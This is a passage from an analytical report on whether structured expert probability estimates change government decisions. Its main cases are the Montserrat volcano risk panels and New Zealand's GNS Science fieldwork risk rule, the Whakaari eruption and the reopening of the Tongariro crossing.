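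About 32 percent of the control municipalities adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the plausible range is from about zero to 21 points. The estimate was the same when the researchers used only answers from finance staff, who had less reason than mayors to give answers that would please the organizers. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, which implies that the invitation raised adoption by roughly four points on average across all invited municipalities.

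This randomized trial is the strongest evidence among these studies that giving officials information can change what a government does (instrumental use). But the session also told mayors that the policy existed and explained how to write the letters. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. If so, the trial supports giving officials clear advice more than giving them numbers.

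The policy was also easy to adopt, because reminder letters are cheap, provoke little opposition, and help mayors raise money. Elicitations more often concern actions that are expensive if the warning proves wrong, such as evacuating a town or refusing a license.

### Cities and their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to official letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities ought to have been especially likely to use this evidence because they had commissioned it themselves, their staff had helped design the changes, and most legal and political obstacles were out of the way before each trial began. The researchers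 later asked every department whether it had kept using the new version.

Cities adopted the tested change in 27 percent of the 73 trials. Adoption was 30 percent after a positive and statistically significant result, and 25 percent after a negative one. By the counterfactual test, most of these results made little difference, because cities adopted the change about as often when the evidence was against it. Larger effects may have mattered somewhat, since adoption rose from 17 percent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent in the third with the largest, but there were too few trials to tell whether this was chance.

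The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending a similar letter or email before the trial. Adoption followed 14 of the 21 trials where it had, and 6 of the 52 where the communication was new. Academics and staff of similar teams had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. The researchers attribute it to inertia, because rewording a letter that goes out every month takes little effort, while a new letter needs somebody to keep sending it after the trial. City employees who had not adopted a successful change said that priority from their leaders would help most, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful factors.

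Whether a trial used an existing letter was not randomized, so some unmeasured difference between projects could explain part of the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in municipalities that already sent some kind of reminder, though they note that another model could explain this. If inertia is the reason for the gap, an elicited probability should have more influence when it replaces a number in a calculation officials already make.

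### Stakes, politics and rival advice

The officers who read about the hostage raid had no power to order it, and nobody argued against the estimate they were given. In a real crisis, an official may hear from an observatory, a university scientist who disagrees with it, and a mayor worried about the tourist season. Higher stakes could make officials study a probability more closely, or make them look for whichever adviser supports the choice that is easiest to defend. These experiments do not show which is more common. The Brazilian and American studies followed real governments, but the stakes were low, since a mistake would have wasted only some postage.

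The information in these experiments also differs from an elicited judgment. Mayors and city staff received the results of trials, which officials may trust more than experts' opinions about something nobody has measured. Friedman and colleagues compared expressing the same estimate as a number and as a word. None of these studies compared a structured panel's number with informal advice, and none randomly assigned real decisions to be made with or without a formal elicitation.

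Such a trial would be hard to run on rare decisions. The Brazilian one had 1,818 municipalities and could barely distinguish a ten-point effect from zero, partly because most invited mayors did not attend. Volcanic crises will never be numerous enough for a trial of that size. Regulators who make hundreds of similar decisions a year could run one by randomly choosing which applications go to a panel. Emergency agencies could instead randomize their exercises, giving some teams a panel's estimate and others the usual informal advice. The exercises would reproduce time pressure and conflicting advice, but participants would know that no lives were at stake.

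## Montserrat: seventeen years of elicited risk and few traceable decisions

Volcanic crises are too rare for a randomized trial, but the long eruption on Montserrat, a small British territory in the Caribbean, left an unusually full case record. From 1997 to 2014, scientists repeatedly used structured expert judgment to estimate how dangerous it was to live and work there. With so many assessments, it should be possible to find decisions that changed because of the estimates.

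### Why Montserrat had a panel

In 1976, scientists on nearby Guadeloupe quarrelled publicly over whether a major eruption was coming, the kind of problem that such a panel could solve. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff, who led the doubters, seemed to have been right, but Sparks and Aspinall think the cautious scientists better understood how little anybody knew about the volcano. They also argue that weighting experts by their scores, as the Classical Model does, limits the influence of loud or overconfident people.

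About 12,000 people lived on Montserrat when the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995. Neither the island's government nor the UK's had a plan for a volcanic emergency. Pyroclastic flows and explosions destroyed Plymouth, the main town, and drove people to the north of the island or abroad. In June 1997 part of the lava dome, a mound of stiff lava growing over the vent, collapsed, and the resulting flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone (Aspinall and Wadge 2015, *Risk assessment case history*).

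Officials had already judged that area too dangerous, so a better probability estimate would have helped only if it had persuaded people to stay out. Such deaths are common. *Livelihoods, wellbeing and the risk to life during volcanic eruptions* found that, globally, 63 percent of deaths caused directly by eruptions happen after the first week, and over 44 percent of these involve people going back into a high-hazard zone. Protecting a livelihood seems to be a strong reason for going back.

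The volcano exploded 75 times between September 22 and October 22, 1997. In November George Foulkes, a development minister, told Parliament that the latest scientific advice had raised further concerns about the safety of the north, which would need urgent assessment (Hansard, November 12, 1997). A Risk Assessment Panel made the first comprehensive assessment that December. The Scientific Advisory Committee replaced it in 2003 and usually met every six months.

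The volcanologists Steve Sparks and Willy Aspinall were central to this work. Sparks chaired the panel and then the committee until 2003, and Aspinall ran the risk assessments from 1997. They also wrote much of the published record, which therefore comes largely from people assessing their own work. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that the authorities had evacuated about 60 percent of the island, and that economic losses had passed $1 billion by 2001.

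### How judgments became a chance of death

At each meeting the experts considered between 10 and 30 scenarios, such as an explosion, a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, usually for the following 12 months. More scenarios would have been too burdensome. The experts discussed the monitoring data, computer models and similar volcanoes, then gave their judgments individually, and the analysts weighted them with the Classical Model. If the answers differed widely, the group could discuss the question again and repeat the elicitation. The experts needed to update the probabilities at the next significant event at the volcano.

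The 1997 panel found extreme events the hardest to judge. One question was about an eruption 100 times more intense than the largest so far. The geological record showed nothing of that size on Montserrat in about 30,000 years. Many experts thought the volcano was too small and had the wrong kind of magma to produce one, but they would not call it impossible. Counting past eruptions would have given a probability of zero, so only expert judgment could provide a usable number.

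The 2002 assessment of the Belham Valley shows how the rest of the calculation worked. A growing lava dome threatened this residential area northwest of the volcano, and the panel wanted to estimate the risk over six months, a period that suited officials. Measurements and models of earlier flows suggested that a collapse of 3 million cubic meters or more would probably reach the lower valley, and one of 10 million would reach the sea. Records of past eruptions suggested that 90 percent of people caught in a flow would die.

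The experts had to estimate probabilities that the models could not, including the chances that the dome would grow toward the valley, that heavy rain would bring it down in a different direction, that the eruption would stop, and that the dome would collapse elsewhere and remove the threat.

Suppose 100 people live in the upper part of a valley like this and 200 live closer to the sea. A panel puts the six-month chance of a flow that covers only the upper part at 2 percent, and the chance of one that covers the whole valley at 0.5 percent. If 90 percent of those caught would die, the individual risk, or chance of being killed, is 2.25 percent (about 1 in 44) for someone in the upper part and 0.45 percent (about 1 in 220) for someone near the sea.

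Societal risk describes how likely it is that a given number of people or more will die at once. In this example, the smaller flow would kill 90 people and the larger one 270, so the chance of at least 90 deaths is 2.5 percent and the chance of at least 270 is 0.5 percent. An F-N curve plots these chances against the number of deaths. In practice the experts give ranges rather than single figures, so a Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each range, calculates the deaths, and repeats this thousands of times. The curve is the average of these runs, and the variation between them shows its uncertainty.

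The panel drew two societal risk curves for the Belham Valley, one with residents at home and one with the area evacuated. Evacuation reduced the risk by a factor of ten, to below the risk from Caribbean hurricanes and close to that from earthquakes. Officials could therefore see how much an evacuation would reduce the risk, which they could not have learned from the probability of collapse alone.

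Aspinall and Wadge report that the authorities particularly liked a chart comparing individual risks with those of everyday hazards and occupations. F-N curves are harder to use. They are typically close to straight lines for industrial accidents, but have humps for a volcano because it can kill people in several ways, with very different death tolls.

### Testing the forecasts

The committee also checked its forecasts against what the volcano did, which few users of elicitation can do. It used the Brier skill score, a measure from weather forecasting. The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The skill score compares this with a baseline forecast:

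skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

A positive skill score means the forecast beat the baseline. Suppose the committee gives a collapse a 10 percent chance and the baseline gives it 50 percent. If there is no collapse, the committee scores 0.01 and the baseline 0.25, so the skill score is 0.96. If there is a collapse, the committee scores 0.81 and the baseline still scores 0.25, so the skill score is −2.24.

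Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 scenario probabilities and classed 75 as life-critical. Of those 75, 83 percent (about 62) had a positive skill score. Aspinall and Wadge also report that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity they had allowed for.

The test shows that the experts knew something, but it set a low standard. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline as "uninformed". If that baseline was 50 percent, as in the example, an expert who answered 10 percent to every question would have beaten it each time the event did not occur, and most of the dangerous events possible on a volcano do not occur in a given year. The share of positive scores also ignores the size of the misses, and a miss like the one in the example would outweigh two successes.

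Without the committee, officials would have asked the staff of the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, who watched the volcano every day. A more useful test would have compared the committee's probabilities with estimates the staff made independently. Aspinall and Wadge report no such comparison, so the scores do not show that the protocol improved on the advice officials already had.

### What the authorities did with the assessments

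Officials changed the boundaries of the danger zones many times, but Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that "few if any" of these changes "can be directly linked to specific" advice from the Scientific Advisory Committee. They say most of the changes were consistent with the risk levels the scientists had assessed. The link is hard to trace partly because the observatory, not the committee, gave day-to-day guidance and recommended changes in the hazard level, which was the main cue for action. The authorities also gave the committee no formal feedback on why they moved a boundary.

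Consistency between the zones and the committee's assessments is weak evidence that officials followed the committee. The committee relied on the same monitoring data as the observatory, so the zones would look the same if officials had followed the observatory instead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a case where the committee and the observatory disagreed, and the published account identifies none.

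The authorities had no criterion for tolerable volcanic risk either, and they did not use the cost-loss rule or anything like it. So, as on Guadeloupe, the record cannot show how low the risk had to be for an area to stay open.

Aspinall and Wadge nevertheless credit the assessments with saving lives. They write that several later flows traveled further toward populated areas and could easily have injured or killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions in response to the advice. They also write that risk-informed measures prevented any deaths from the volcano after June 1997. The restrictions probably did save lives, but the claim that officials acted in response to the committee fits poorly with the admission that hardly any decision can be traced to it. The observatory's warnings could have led to the same restrictions.

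The evacuation of the Belham Valley is the most traceable zoning decision. Sparks and Aspinall write that the authorities evacuated the area after October 8, 2002, on the basis of scientific advice, and the panel had calculated the benefit of doing so. A 2003 news report in *Science* attributes the governor's decision to the growth of the dome toward the north. Both accounts can be true, but if the governor knew that the dome was growing toward people's homes, the panel's graph showing a tenfold reduction in risk may not have been needed. Residents returned in August 2003, a decision that needed little elicitation because a huge collapse to the east had removed most of the dome's threat to the valley.

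### Whether people could stay on the island

A much bigger question in 1997 was whether anyone should stay on Montserrat. The north was the only refuge, and if a large explosive eruption could reach it, the UK would have to consider evacuating everyone. An elicitation of extreme events suited this question well because the answer depended on probabilities nobody could measure.

The timing leaves some doubt about how much the answer mattered. The UK National Archives' entry for the Ministry of Defence's *Communication RE scientific advice report* (1997), a letter dated December 23, lists a commitment to residents remaining on the island. It also shows that officials were still awaiting the scientists' report and final risk analysis. If ministers had already made the commitment, the analysis could only have confirmed it or embarrassed them. However, the panel had met in early December, so ministers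 may have known roughly what it would conclude, and the entry does not show whether the commitment was conditional.

On December 26 the volcano had its largest collapse so far. The main damage was in the southwest, but scientists judged that a similar collapse to the north would probably have been worse. The policy of supporting people who stayed did not change after this either. The panel may well have still thought the north safe enough, in which case the policy was consistent with its advice.

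A later assessment did reach Parliament. In March 1999 the development secretary, Clare Short, reported its conclusion that there had been no new magmatic eruption for a year and that the risk of a major eruption was now similar to that on other Caribbean volcanic islands (Hansard for March 31, 1999). She announced no change of policy in that answer. Lava began to emerge again that November (Wadge, Voight and colleagues, *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*). This does not show that the assessment was wrong, since a low risk is not zero, but it would have been a mistake to read it as an all-clear.

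Money also affected what the government did. The UK government's *Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Monserrat Volcanic Emergency* found that there was no clear budget ceiling before June 1998 and no agreed standard for appropriate assistance, which led to negotiation and delay. An estimate of the chance of an eruption could not have settled who would pay for houses in the north. The same evaluation criticized the 1995 procedures as inadequate for anticipating and monitoring the growing risk, but found that the government progressively secured the best scientific advice. That finding covers the advice as a whole, including the monitoring.

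### The case for influence

The University of Bristol, where Sparks and Aspinall worked, makes much bolder claims in *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, a submission to the Research Excellence Framework. It says that decisions about planning in the north "can be attributed directly to Bristol researchers". The Framework is the national exercise that grades British universities' research and helps determine their funding. Part of the grade depends on showing that research had effects outside academia, so Bristol had a strong incentive to present the connection as direct.

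The submission's best evidence is a statement by the Foreign Office, one of the bodies responsible for the decisions. According to the statement, quantifying the risk let the UK and Montserrat governments begin "a more rational plan for responding to the volcano" and, in particular, helped with the early planning of long-term facilities in the north for people who wanted to stay. Few elicitations have testimony like this from the officials who used them.

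However, the Foreign Office wrote the statement more than a decade after the events, to corroborate a university's claim. It had also commissioned the advisory committee, so it had some interest in describing the committee as worthwhile. And planning better facilities for people who had already chosen to stay is different from deciding whether they could stay. The statement is good evidence that the risk figures influenced how officials saw the problem (conceptual use), but weaker evidence that the figures changed what the governments decided.

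The submission also quotes the head of disaster management for the UK's overseas territories, who had no doubt that scientists' work had saved scores of lives or more. The official credited hazard maps, educational programs, daily scientific reports in language the community understood, and close cooperation with the government, a list that does not include elicited probabilities.

Some of the quantified risk did not come from expert judgment. When the authorities asked how long the eruption would last, scientists answered with statistics on 137 earlier eruptions. The UK government planned the island's development with the help of maps showing the chance that falling ash would damage crops or roofs, and these maps came from a physical model and wind records. Any of this could have helped officials plan more rationally, so the Foreign Office's praise for quantified risk cannot be credited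 to elicitation alone.

Sand mining is a more specific example. Volcanic sand had become an important source of income on Montserrat, but the trucks carrying it were damaging the roads and bothering residents. Exporting the sand from the old port at Plymouth would have avoided this but sent workers into a potentially dangerous area. A committee of the Montserrat government asked the scientists to assess the options. Using flow models, statistics on past collapses and formal elicitation, they estimated that the workers' risk would be 8 to 20 times that of UK workers in extractive industries, which meant extra monitoring and safety measures. The observatory states that "as a result" controlled export from the Plymouth jetty went ahead.

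This comes closer to instrumental use than any of the zoning decisions. The government asked for advice before it decided, the scientists assessed the actual options, and the decision followed. The advice may have been the reason for the controls, but the government set no limit on acceptable occupational risk, and a figure of 8 to 20 times the UK level could equally have justified a refusal. The need to earn money may have settled whether to export, while the risk assessment influenced only how. The observatory is not an independent source either, since Sparks and Aspinall had been its chief scientists and the submission describes it as one of their achievements.

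### What volcanologists want from a formal process

Scientists can value an elicitation even if it changes no decision. *The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology* (Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo, 2012) combined a global survey of volcanologists with a detailed qualitative study of elicitation on Montserrat. Many volcanologists were open to such methods, but some had concerns like those raised in the long dispute over probabilistic earthquake hazard assessment.

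Aspinall (2012) published a comment on *Social studies of volcanology*, another article by the same three researchers. In *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall*, they agreed with much of it. They accepted that Cooke's method can increase objectivity, quantify some of the uncertainty and hold scientists accountable, which Aspinall had argued is especially important in litigious times. They still maintained that the method is subjective, because it depends on what experts believe and how they think about probability. They did not consider this a defect, since subjective judgment lets a panel use knowledge that is hard to express as data. The exchange does not show whether officials act on the results.

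Volcanologists had particular reason to worry about litigation after Italian prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for manslaughter following the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila. For *Hazard communication by volcanologists*, Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie (2018) surveyed 33 experienced volcanologists after the trial about what mattered in their hazard assessments, and interviewed 18 of them at length. The respondents rated 42 qualities, which the researchers ranked by their share of the maximum possible score.

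| Quality of the assessment | Rank of 42 | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses monitoring data from the volcano itself | 6 | 88% |
| Several experts deliberate together | 13 | 83% |
| Defensible process | 19 | 80% |
| Documented process | 24 | 78% |
| Formal expert elicitation | 33 | 65% |
| Probabilistic tools | 39 | 53% |

These scientists wanted experts to confer and a process they could defend, but were less convinced that it had to be a formal elicitation. Even so, the typical respondent rated formal elicitation "very important", and it is one way to make a process defensible, so the two preferences overlap. The sample was small, and Bretton and colleagues acknowledge that it may lean toward English-speaking countries and the northern hemisphere. They also surveyed no decision-makers, so the ranking does not show what officials would have found useful.

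A defensible record may make officials more willing to act, as Marzocchi and Woo hoped, but Bretton and colleagues warn that officials may try to shift some of their responsibility onto the experts. A published probability could make this easier, especially where nobody has stated what level of risk is acceptable.

### Advice in a hurry

In 2011 and 2012, the Greek island of Santorini showed unrest, including earthquakes and rising ground. The UK government was worried about its citizens there, since evacuating large numbers of people from a small island would be difficult, so it asked scientists for urgent advice. Aspinall built a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to the signs they would produce and updates the probability of each cause as observations arrive. It covered four signs: earthquakes from breaking rock, tremors typical of moving magma or gas, ground swelling,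 and volcanic gas.

Aspinall chose the starting probabilities alone, in a few hours. The intervals between past eruptions suggested about a 2 percent chance in any year, but a statistical model that allowed for the time since the last eruption gave 0.6 percent. He used the higher figure out of caution. With all four signs clearly present, the network gave a probability of about 77 percent for a lava flow or dome within 12 months.

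The plan was to have experts examine these numbers if the crisis worsened, but the unrest and official anxiety faded before a formal elicitation took place. When the UK government needed a probability quickly, it therefore got one from a single experienced scientist. A structured panel has to improve on this kind of advice. Santorini also gave Aspinall a reason to recommend that experts do such work before a crisis. The University of Bristol's *Emeritus Professor Willy Aspinall* page now lists a formal elicitation on Kolumbo, a nearby underwater volcanic field, among the 2025 publications.

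Scientists in the Caribbean continued to use elicitation after Montserrat. During the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière on St. Vincent, they regularly estimated the likelihood of eruption scenarios to inform emergency advice, as *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano* describes. They also assessed the risk to colleagues installing monitoring equipment near the volcano. They set a threshold of acceptable risk for that fieldwork, which had not been done for Montserrat's public zones.

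## New Zealand: eruption odds tied to a rule on who may go

In November 2012, the Te Maari vent on Tongariro, a volcano in New Zealand's North Island, erupted without useful warning a few minutes after four scientists working there had left. Three of them worked for GNS Science, the state research institute that monitors the country's volcanoes. After an investigation recommended a quantitative way of judging when staff could go into the field, the institute built one. It stated in advance how much risk to its staff was too much, which the authorities on Montserrat never did for residents.

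After an eruption killed a conservation worker on Raoul Island in 2006, GNS Science began estimating the hourly risk to its staff during fieldwork. It used only records of past eruptions, so the estimate was the same whether a volcano was calm or restless. The new system added a current estimate from specialists and a rule for acting on it. Deligne, Jolly and colleagues (2018) describe the system in *Evaluating life-safety risk for fieldwork on active volcanoes*. They built and ran it, and Jolly was head of the volcanology department when development began, so their account is well informed but not independent.

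### From an email to a permission

When GNS Science needs a new estimate, a moderator emails the monitoring team. In January 2016 the moderator asked how likely the island volcano Whakaari (White Island) was to erupt within thirteen weeks with effects beyond the rim of its crater complex. Each specialist replies with a best guess, a minimum and a maximum, and can add reasons. At least eight must answer, including a geochemist, a geophysicist and a geologist. Only the moderator knows who took part.

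This protocol is light, with no seed questions, weights or required discussion. The moderator pools all the answers, counts each best guess twice, and takes the 84th percentile as the probability of an eruption, which builds in some caution. Deligne and colleagues admit that the method has problems, partly because specialists disagree about what a minimum or maximum means.

The period the estimate covers depends on the volcanic alert level, a scale from 0 to 5 that describes a volcano's current activity. The period is normally thirteen weeks at level 1, four weeks at level 2 and one week at level 3 or above. Any team member can call for a new estimate at any time.

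A spreadsheet then converts the probability P over a period of h hours into a probability for a single hour:

hourly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/h)

Whakaari erupted on the night of April 27, 2016, and the next day the team put the chance of another eruption within a week at 30 percent, or about 2.1 in 1,000 for any one hour. The spreadsheet assumes that 90 percent of eruptions are small, 9 percent moderate and 1 percent large. For each size, experts also estimated the chance that flying rocks, pyroclastic flows or blasts near the vent would kill someone at a given distance. The total risk of death at an observation point 100 meters from the vent was 3.2 in 10,000 an hour. A line fitted through the risks at four such sites gives the risk everywhere else, and the risk determines who has to approve a trip.

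| Hourly risk of death | Who decides | Time to use up a 1 in 10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Staff, under normal field procedures | More than 10 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Head of the volcanology department | 1 to 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Director of the natural hazards division as well, in exceptional circumstances only | 6 minutes to 1 hour |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Nobody may go | Less than 6 minutes |

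The last column shows where the limits come from. Safety guidance widely treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most an employer should accept. GNS Science estimates that its active field staff spend about ten hours a year in the most dangerous places, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour would bring them to that annual limit. Staff can refuse any trip, whatever the estimated risk.

Below the top level, a higher estimate passes the decision to someone more senior rather than forbidding the visit. That person weighs the danger against the value of the data. The rule puts no figure on that value, so it is not a cost-loss threshold.

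Even the outright ban depends on a modeling choice. On April 28, 2016, the calculated risk at Whakaari's vent was 2.1 in 1,000 an hour, twice the level at which nobody may go. But the map's zones were based on the fitted line, which puts the risk at the vent at about 0.9 in 1,000, so the map showed no exclusion zone. Deligne and colleagues write that no calculation at a New Zealand volcano had yet reached the level for a ban.

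### Testing the rule on Te Maari

Deligne and colleagues later checked whether the system would have required a manager's approval on the day of the near miss. In October 2012, the month before the near miss, a group of experts had estimated an 8 percent chance of another eruption at Te Maari within 90 days. Assuming that an eruption would kill anyone at the vent, a person there faced a 3.86 in 100,000 risk of death per hour.

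The historical record gave a competing estimate. If Tongariro was entering a decade like the one from 1886 to 1897, the worst case considered, the chance of an eruption was about 27 percent a year, or 3.59 in 100,000 an hour.

Both figures fall in the band where the head of the department must approve the trip, so the elicitation changed nothing at the vent. The rule itself would have made a difference only by requiring a conversation with the department head, who could still have approved the trip. The elicitation would have mattered there only if the experts' estimate had been below about 2 percent or above about 19 percent.

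The two calculations diverge farther from the vent. When only flying rocks were counted, the zone needing approval extended 420 meters with the historical figures and 570 meters with the experts' figures, so the elicitation would have mattered to somebody working 500 meters away. Part of that gap comes from the experts' different assumptions about the rocks. Adding pyroclastic flows to the historical calculation moved the boundary to 700 meters, a larger change than eliciting the probability made. Scientists had underrated that hazard at Te Maari in 2012.

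### Where the estimate did the work

The historical record at Whakaari is a poor guide to the chance of an eruption. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* (2018) reports that the chance of a dangerous eruption in any month was about 14 percent from 1976 to 2000 and about 2 percent from 2001 to mid-2018. Unlike the institute's earthquake scientists, the monitoring team had no shared forecasting model to help it choose between these rates.

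The 30 percent estimate from April 2016 was about 80 times the hourly rate implied by the more recent record. Under that estimate, going within 520 meters of the vent required the director's approval, and going between 520 and 1,060 meters required the department head's. The second zone includes the ruined factory 750 meters away that serves as a landmark. With the 2 percent figure, the same spreadsheet would have required approval only within about 20 meters of the vent.

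However, nobody would have used a long-run average on the morning after an eruption. Without a protocol, the head of the department would have asked a few colleagues, who would also have given a high number. A fairer test is how low their number could have been without changing who had to approve a trip. Scientists sample a gas vent 350 meters from the crater, and on the fitted line a trip there needed the director's approval if the weekly estimate was above roughly 16 percent. An informal guess of 20 percent would have required the same approval, but a guess of 10 percent would not.

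Deligne and colleagues report that the system changed what staff did. Because of the calculated risk, they write, staff left some data uncollected, and in other cases spent less time in certain areas and collected less. Some staff would argue that the losses included perishable data they needed to interpret the volcano. Because GNS Science set the rule before it had the numbers, this is better evidence of instrumental use than anything from Montserrat. It is also more believable because the system's designers are admitting a drawback. But they name no particular trip, and they don't separate the effect of the elicited probability from that of the hazard estimates or the rule itself. Anyone with the institute's dated estimates and trip requests could settle this by substituting another probability and seeing which approvals change.

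Managers seem to follow the number more strictly than the rule requires. Deligne and colleagues say the system isn't meant to be prescriptive but heavily influences decisions, because a manager who sent staff into a high calculated risk would find that hard to defend after an accident. The documented probability makes managers more willing to refuse to send staff, whereas Marzocchi and Woo hoped it would make officials more willing to act. Some of the harm falls on the public, who depend on forecasts made with less data.

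Risk estimates can also have unintended effects. After the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens in the United States, the volcanologist Chris Newhall calculated the risk to people working in the blast zone. Newhall told Deligne and colleagues that forestry workers used his analysis to win double pay for going in, arguing that the work doubled their risk. Deligne and colleagues think employers should never pay people to accept more danger.

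### Whakaari in December 2019

The fieldwork rule did not cover the public. GNS Science used the results internally and did not offer them as a basis for decisions about public access, although conservation staff and university researchers who worked with its scientists sometimes followed them. Deligne and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the public could at times visit places where GNS Science staff could not go. When that happened, GNS Science announced that its staff were staying away.

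Whakaari was a popular destination for boat and helicopter tours. On October 29, 2019, the specialists' estimate was equivalent to a 0.1 to 0.2 percent daily chance of an eruption. The alert level rose from 1 to 2 on November 18. On December 2, the team put the chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent area within four weeks at 8 percent (median) to 14 percent (84th percentile). That was the last estimate before the volcano erupted on the afternoon of December 9. Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died (SunLive, *Whakaari eruption coronial inquest to begin*, 2025).

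A 14 percent chance of an eruption in four weeks meant that a tourist on an hour's visit had roughly a 1 in 4,500 chance of being there when the volcano erupted. Under the hazard settings that GNS Science used in 2016, a 14 percent estimate would have required staff to get a department head's approval to work within about 530 meters of the vent, or about 390 meters if the institute had used the median instead of the 84th percentile. The victims were about halfway between the vent and the sea, roughly 350 meters out, which is within both distances.

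Publishing the estimate might not have stopped visits to the island. The alert level was public, and tours continued for three weeks after it rose. The odds might have deterred some visitors or operators, but a 14 percent chance of eruption over four weeks also meant that the volcano would probably stay quiet, and the people who controlled access had not set a probability above which they would stop visits.

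WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, later prosecuted the island's owners and several tour companies. SunLive's *UK volcanologist weighs in on Whakaari eruption* reports that Steve Sparks, the volcanologist who first chaired the Montserrat panel, gave evidence at the trial. Tour groups were on the island for about 1,350 hours a year, and Sparks took the annual chance of an eruption to be about 30 percent. Multiplying that chance by the share of the year that groups were there gives about a 5 percent chance each year of an eruption with a group on the island. Sparks cited a British rule of thumb for industrial sites that puts the limit for a mass-casualty event at around 1 in 100,000.

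Sparks also told the court that GNS Science's estimate had risen by a factor of about 3.5 between late September and early December, and that the experts' individual answers varied widely. But the 5 percent figure didn't depend on those estimates. Anybody with the visitor timetable and a list of past eruptions could have worked it out years earlier. The island had no stated limit for closing it and nobody with the authority to do so, and a better elicitation would not have supplied either.

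### Odds in public

GNS Science began publishing its odds after the disaster. *Latest calculations show “medium likelihood” of Whakaari/White Island eruption* (GNS Science, 2019) gave a 40 to 60 percent chance of another eruption within 24 hours of the morning of December 11. The estimate was 50 to 60 percent the next day, 35 to 50 percent on December 14 and 30 to 40 percent on December 16. The institute also released its risk maps, which marked in red the area its own staff could not enter. It said it had given this information to police to help them decide about the safety of their personnel (GNS Science, 2019).

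No eruption followed. If the low end of each of those four daily ranges was right, the chance of no eruption over the four days was about 14 percent. At the high end, it was about 5 percent. The specialists may have been unlucky, but they probably overestimated the danger. Natalia Deligne, who moderated the estimates, explained in the series' last bulletin in January 2020 that the team had identified several processes that could set off an eruption and could not forecast any of them well, which kept the odds high (Deligne 2020). By then the estimate was 1 to 2 percent a day.

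### What the court decided

WorkSafe also charged GNS Science over the helicopter pilots it hired to fly its scientists to Whakaari. The pilots had to wait on the island so that everyone could leave in an emergency. The scientists knew the assessed risks and the exclusion zones, but GNS had no formal process for telling the pilots. Some pilots probably heard everything in informal talks before or during a trip, and others did not. Nobody kept records of these talks.

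GNS Science pleaded guilty in 2023, and in March 2024 the judge fined it NZ$54,000 out of a possible NZ$500,000 (Thomas, 2024, *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*). Thomas found that a formal process would have been straightforward and cheap, and that the failure affected every contractor who took staff to the island, on 25 trips in 2019 alone. The consultants who investigated the Te Maari near miss, which led to the fieldwork rule, had specifically recommended risk assessments for contracted pilots.

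The charge did not cover the 22 deaths, the accuracy of the eruption estimates, or whether tourists should have seen them. No GNS Science contractors were on Whakaari when it erupted, and the institute's last trip had been several days earlier. GNS Science's *Whakaari update* describes the charge and sentence as unrelated to the events of December 9. The case does show that an estimate can inform only the people who receive it. A pilot who knew the odds could have asked to wait farther from the vent or declined the job.

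### Reopening the Tongariro Alpine Crossing

Te Maari also lies close to the Tongariro Alpine Crossing, a day walk that attracted more than 71,000 people a year. The Department of Conservation (DOC), which manages the national park, closed the track after eruptions in August and November 2012, then reopened part of it in December. In *Tongariro Alpine Crossing To Re-Open Next Month* (2013), the conservation minister, Nick Smith, announced that the whole track would reopen on May 8. He said the decision was based on GNS Science's risk assessments, which experts from Hawaii Volcanoes National Park had reviewed.

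This looks like instrumental use, because the track reopened after the assessment arrived. But the minister said only that the risk had fallen to "a sufficiently low level", without giving figures for the risk or the level. The volcano had also been quiet for five months, and the winter walking season was approaching. Officials might have reopened the track on the scientists' informal advice.

Later figures show how much the decision depended on the unstated limit. Tony Taig, a risk consultant who helped design the fieldwork rule, collected assessments of this kind for DOC. *Guidelines for DOC on dealing with Natural Hazard Risk* (Taig, 2022) lists a risk of death per crossing of 1.3 to 7 in 100,000, from a May 2013 version of the GNS Science assessment that assumed the volcano was in an eruptive period. Taig suggested that DOC should halt access when the risk per day exceeds 3 in 100,000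 for visitors with a medium appetite for risk, such as people on the popular multi-day Great Walks, or 1 in 10,000 for those on remote and difficult routes. Under the first limit, the low estimate would keep the track open after a review by senior management, and the high estimate would close it. Under the second, the track would stay open on either estimate. The 2013 decision could therefore have depended on the elicited probability or on how much risk the walkers were assumed to accept.

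Taig offered these numbers as a starting point and advised DOC to treat risk levels as guidance. But changes in the alert level now trigger most of DOC's actions, according to its *Managing volcanic risk at Tongariro*. When Tongariro reaches level 1 or 2, DOC asks scientists where the unrest is coming from. If they can confidently trace it to Te Maari or the neighboring cone of Ngāuruhoe, DOC may close only the area within 3 kilometers of that vent. If they can't, or if the source is Red Crater, it closes the entire crossing. DOC also considers the probability of an eruption but calls alert levels its most robust trigger.

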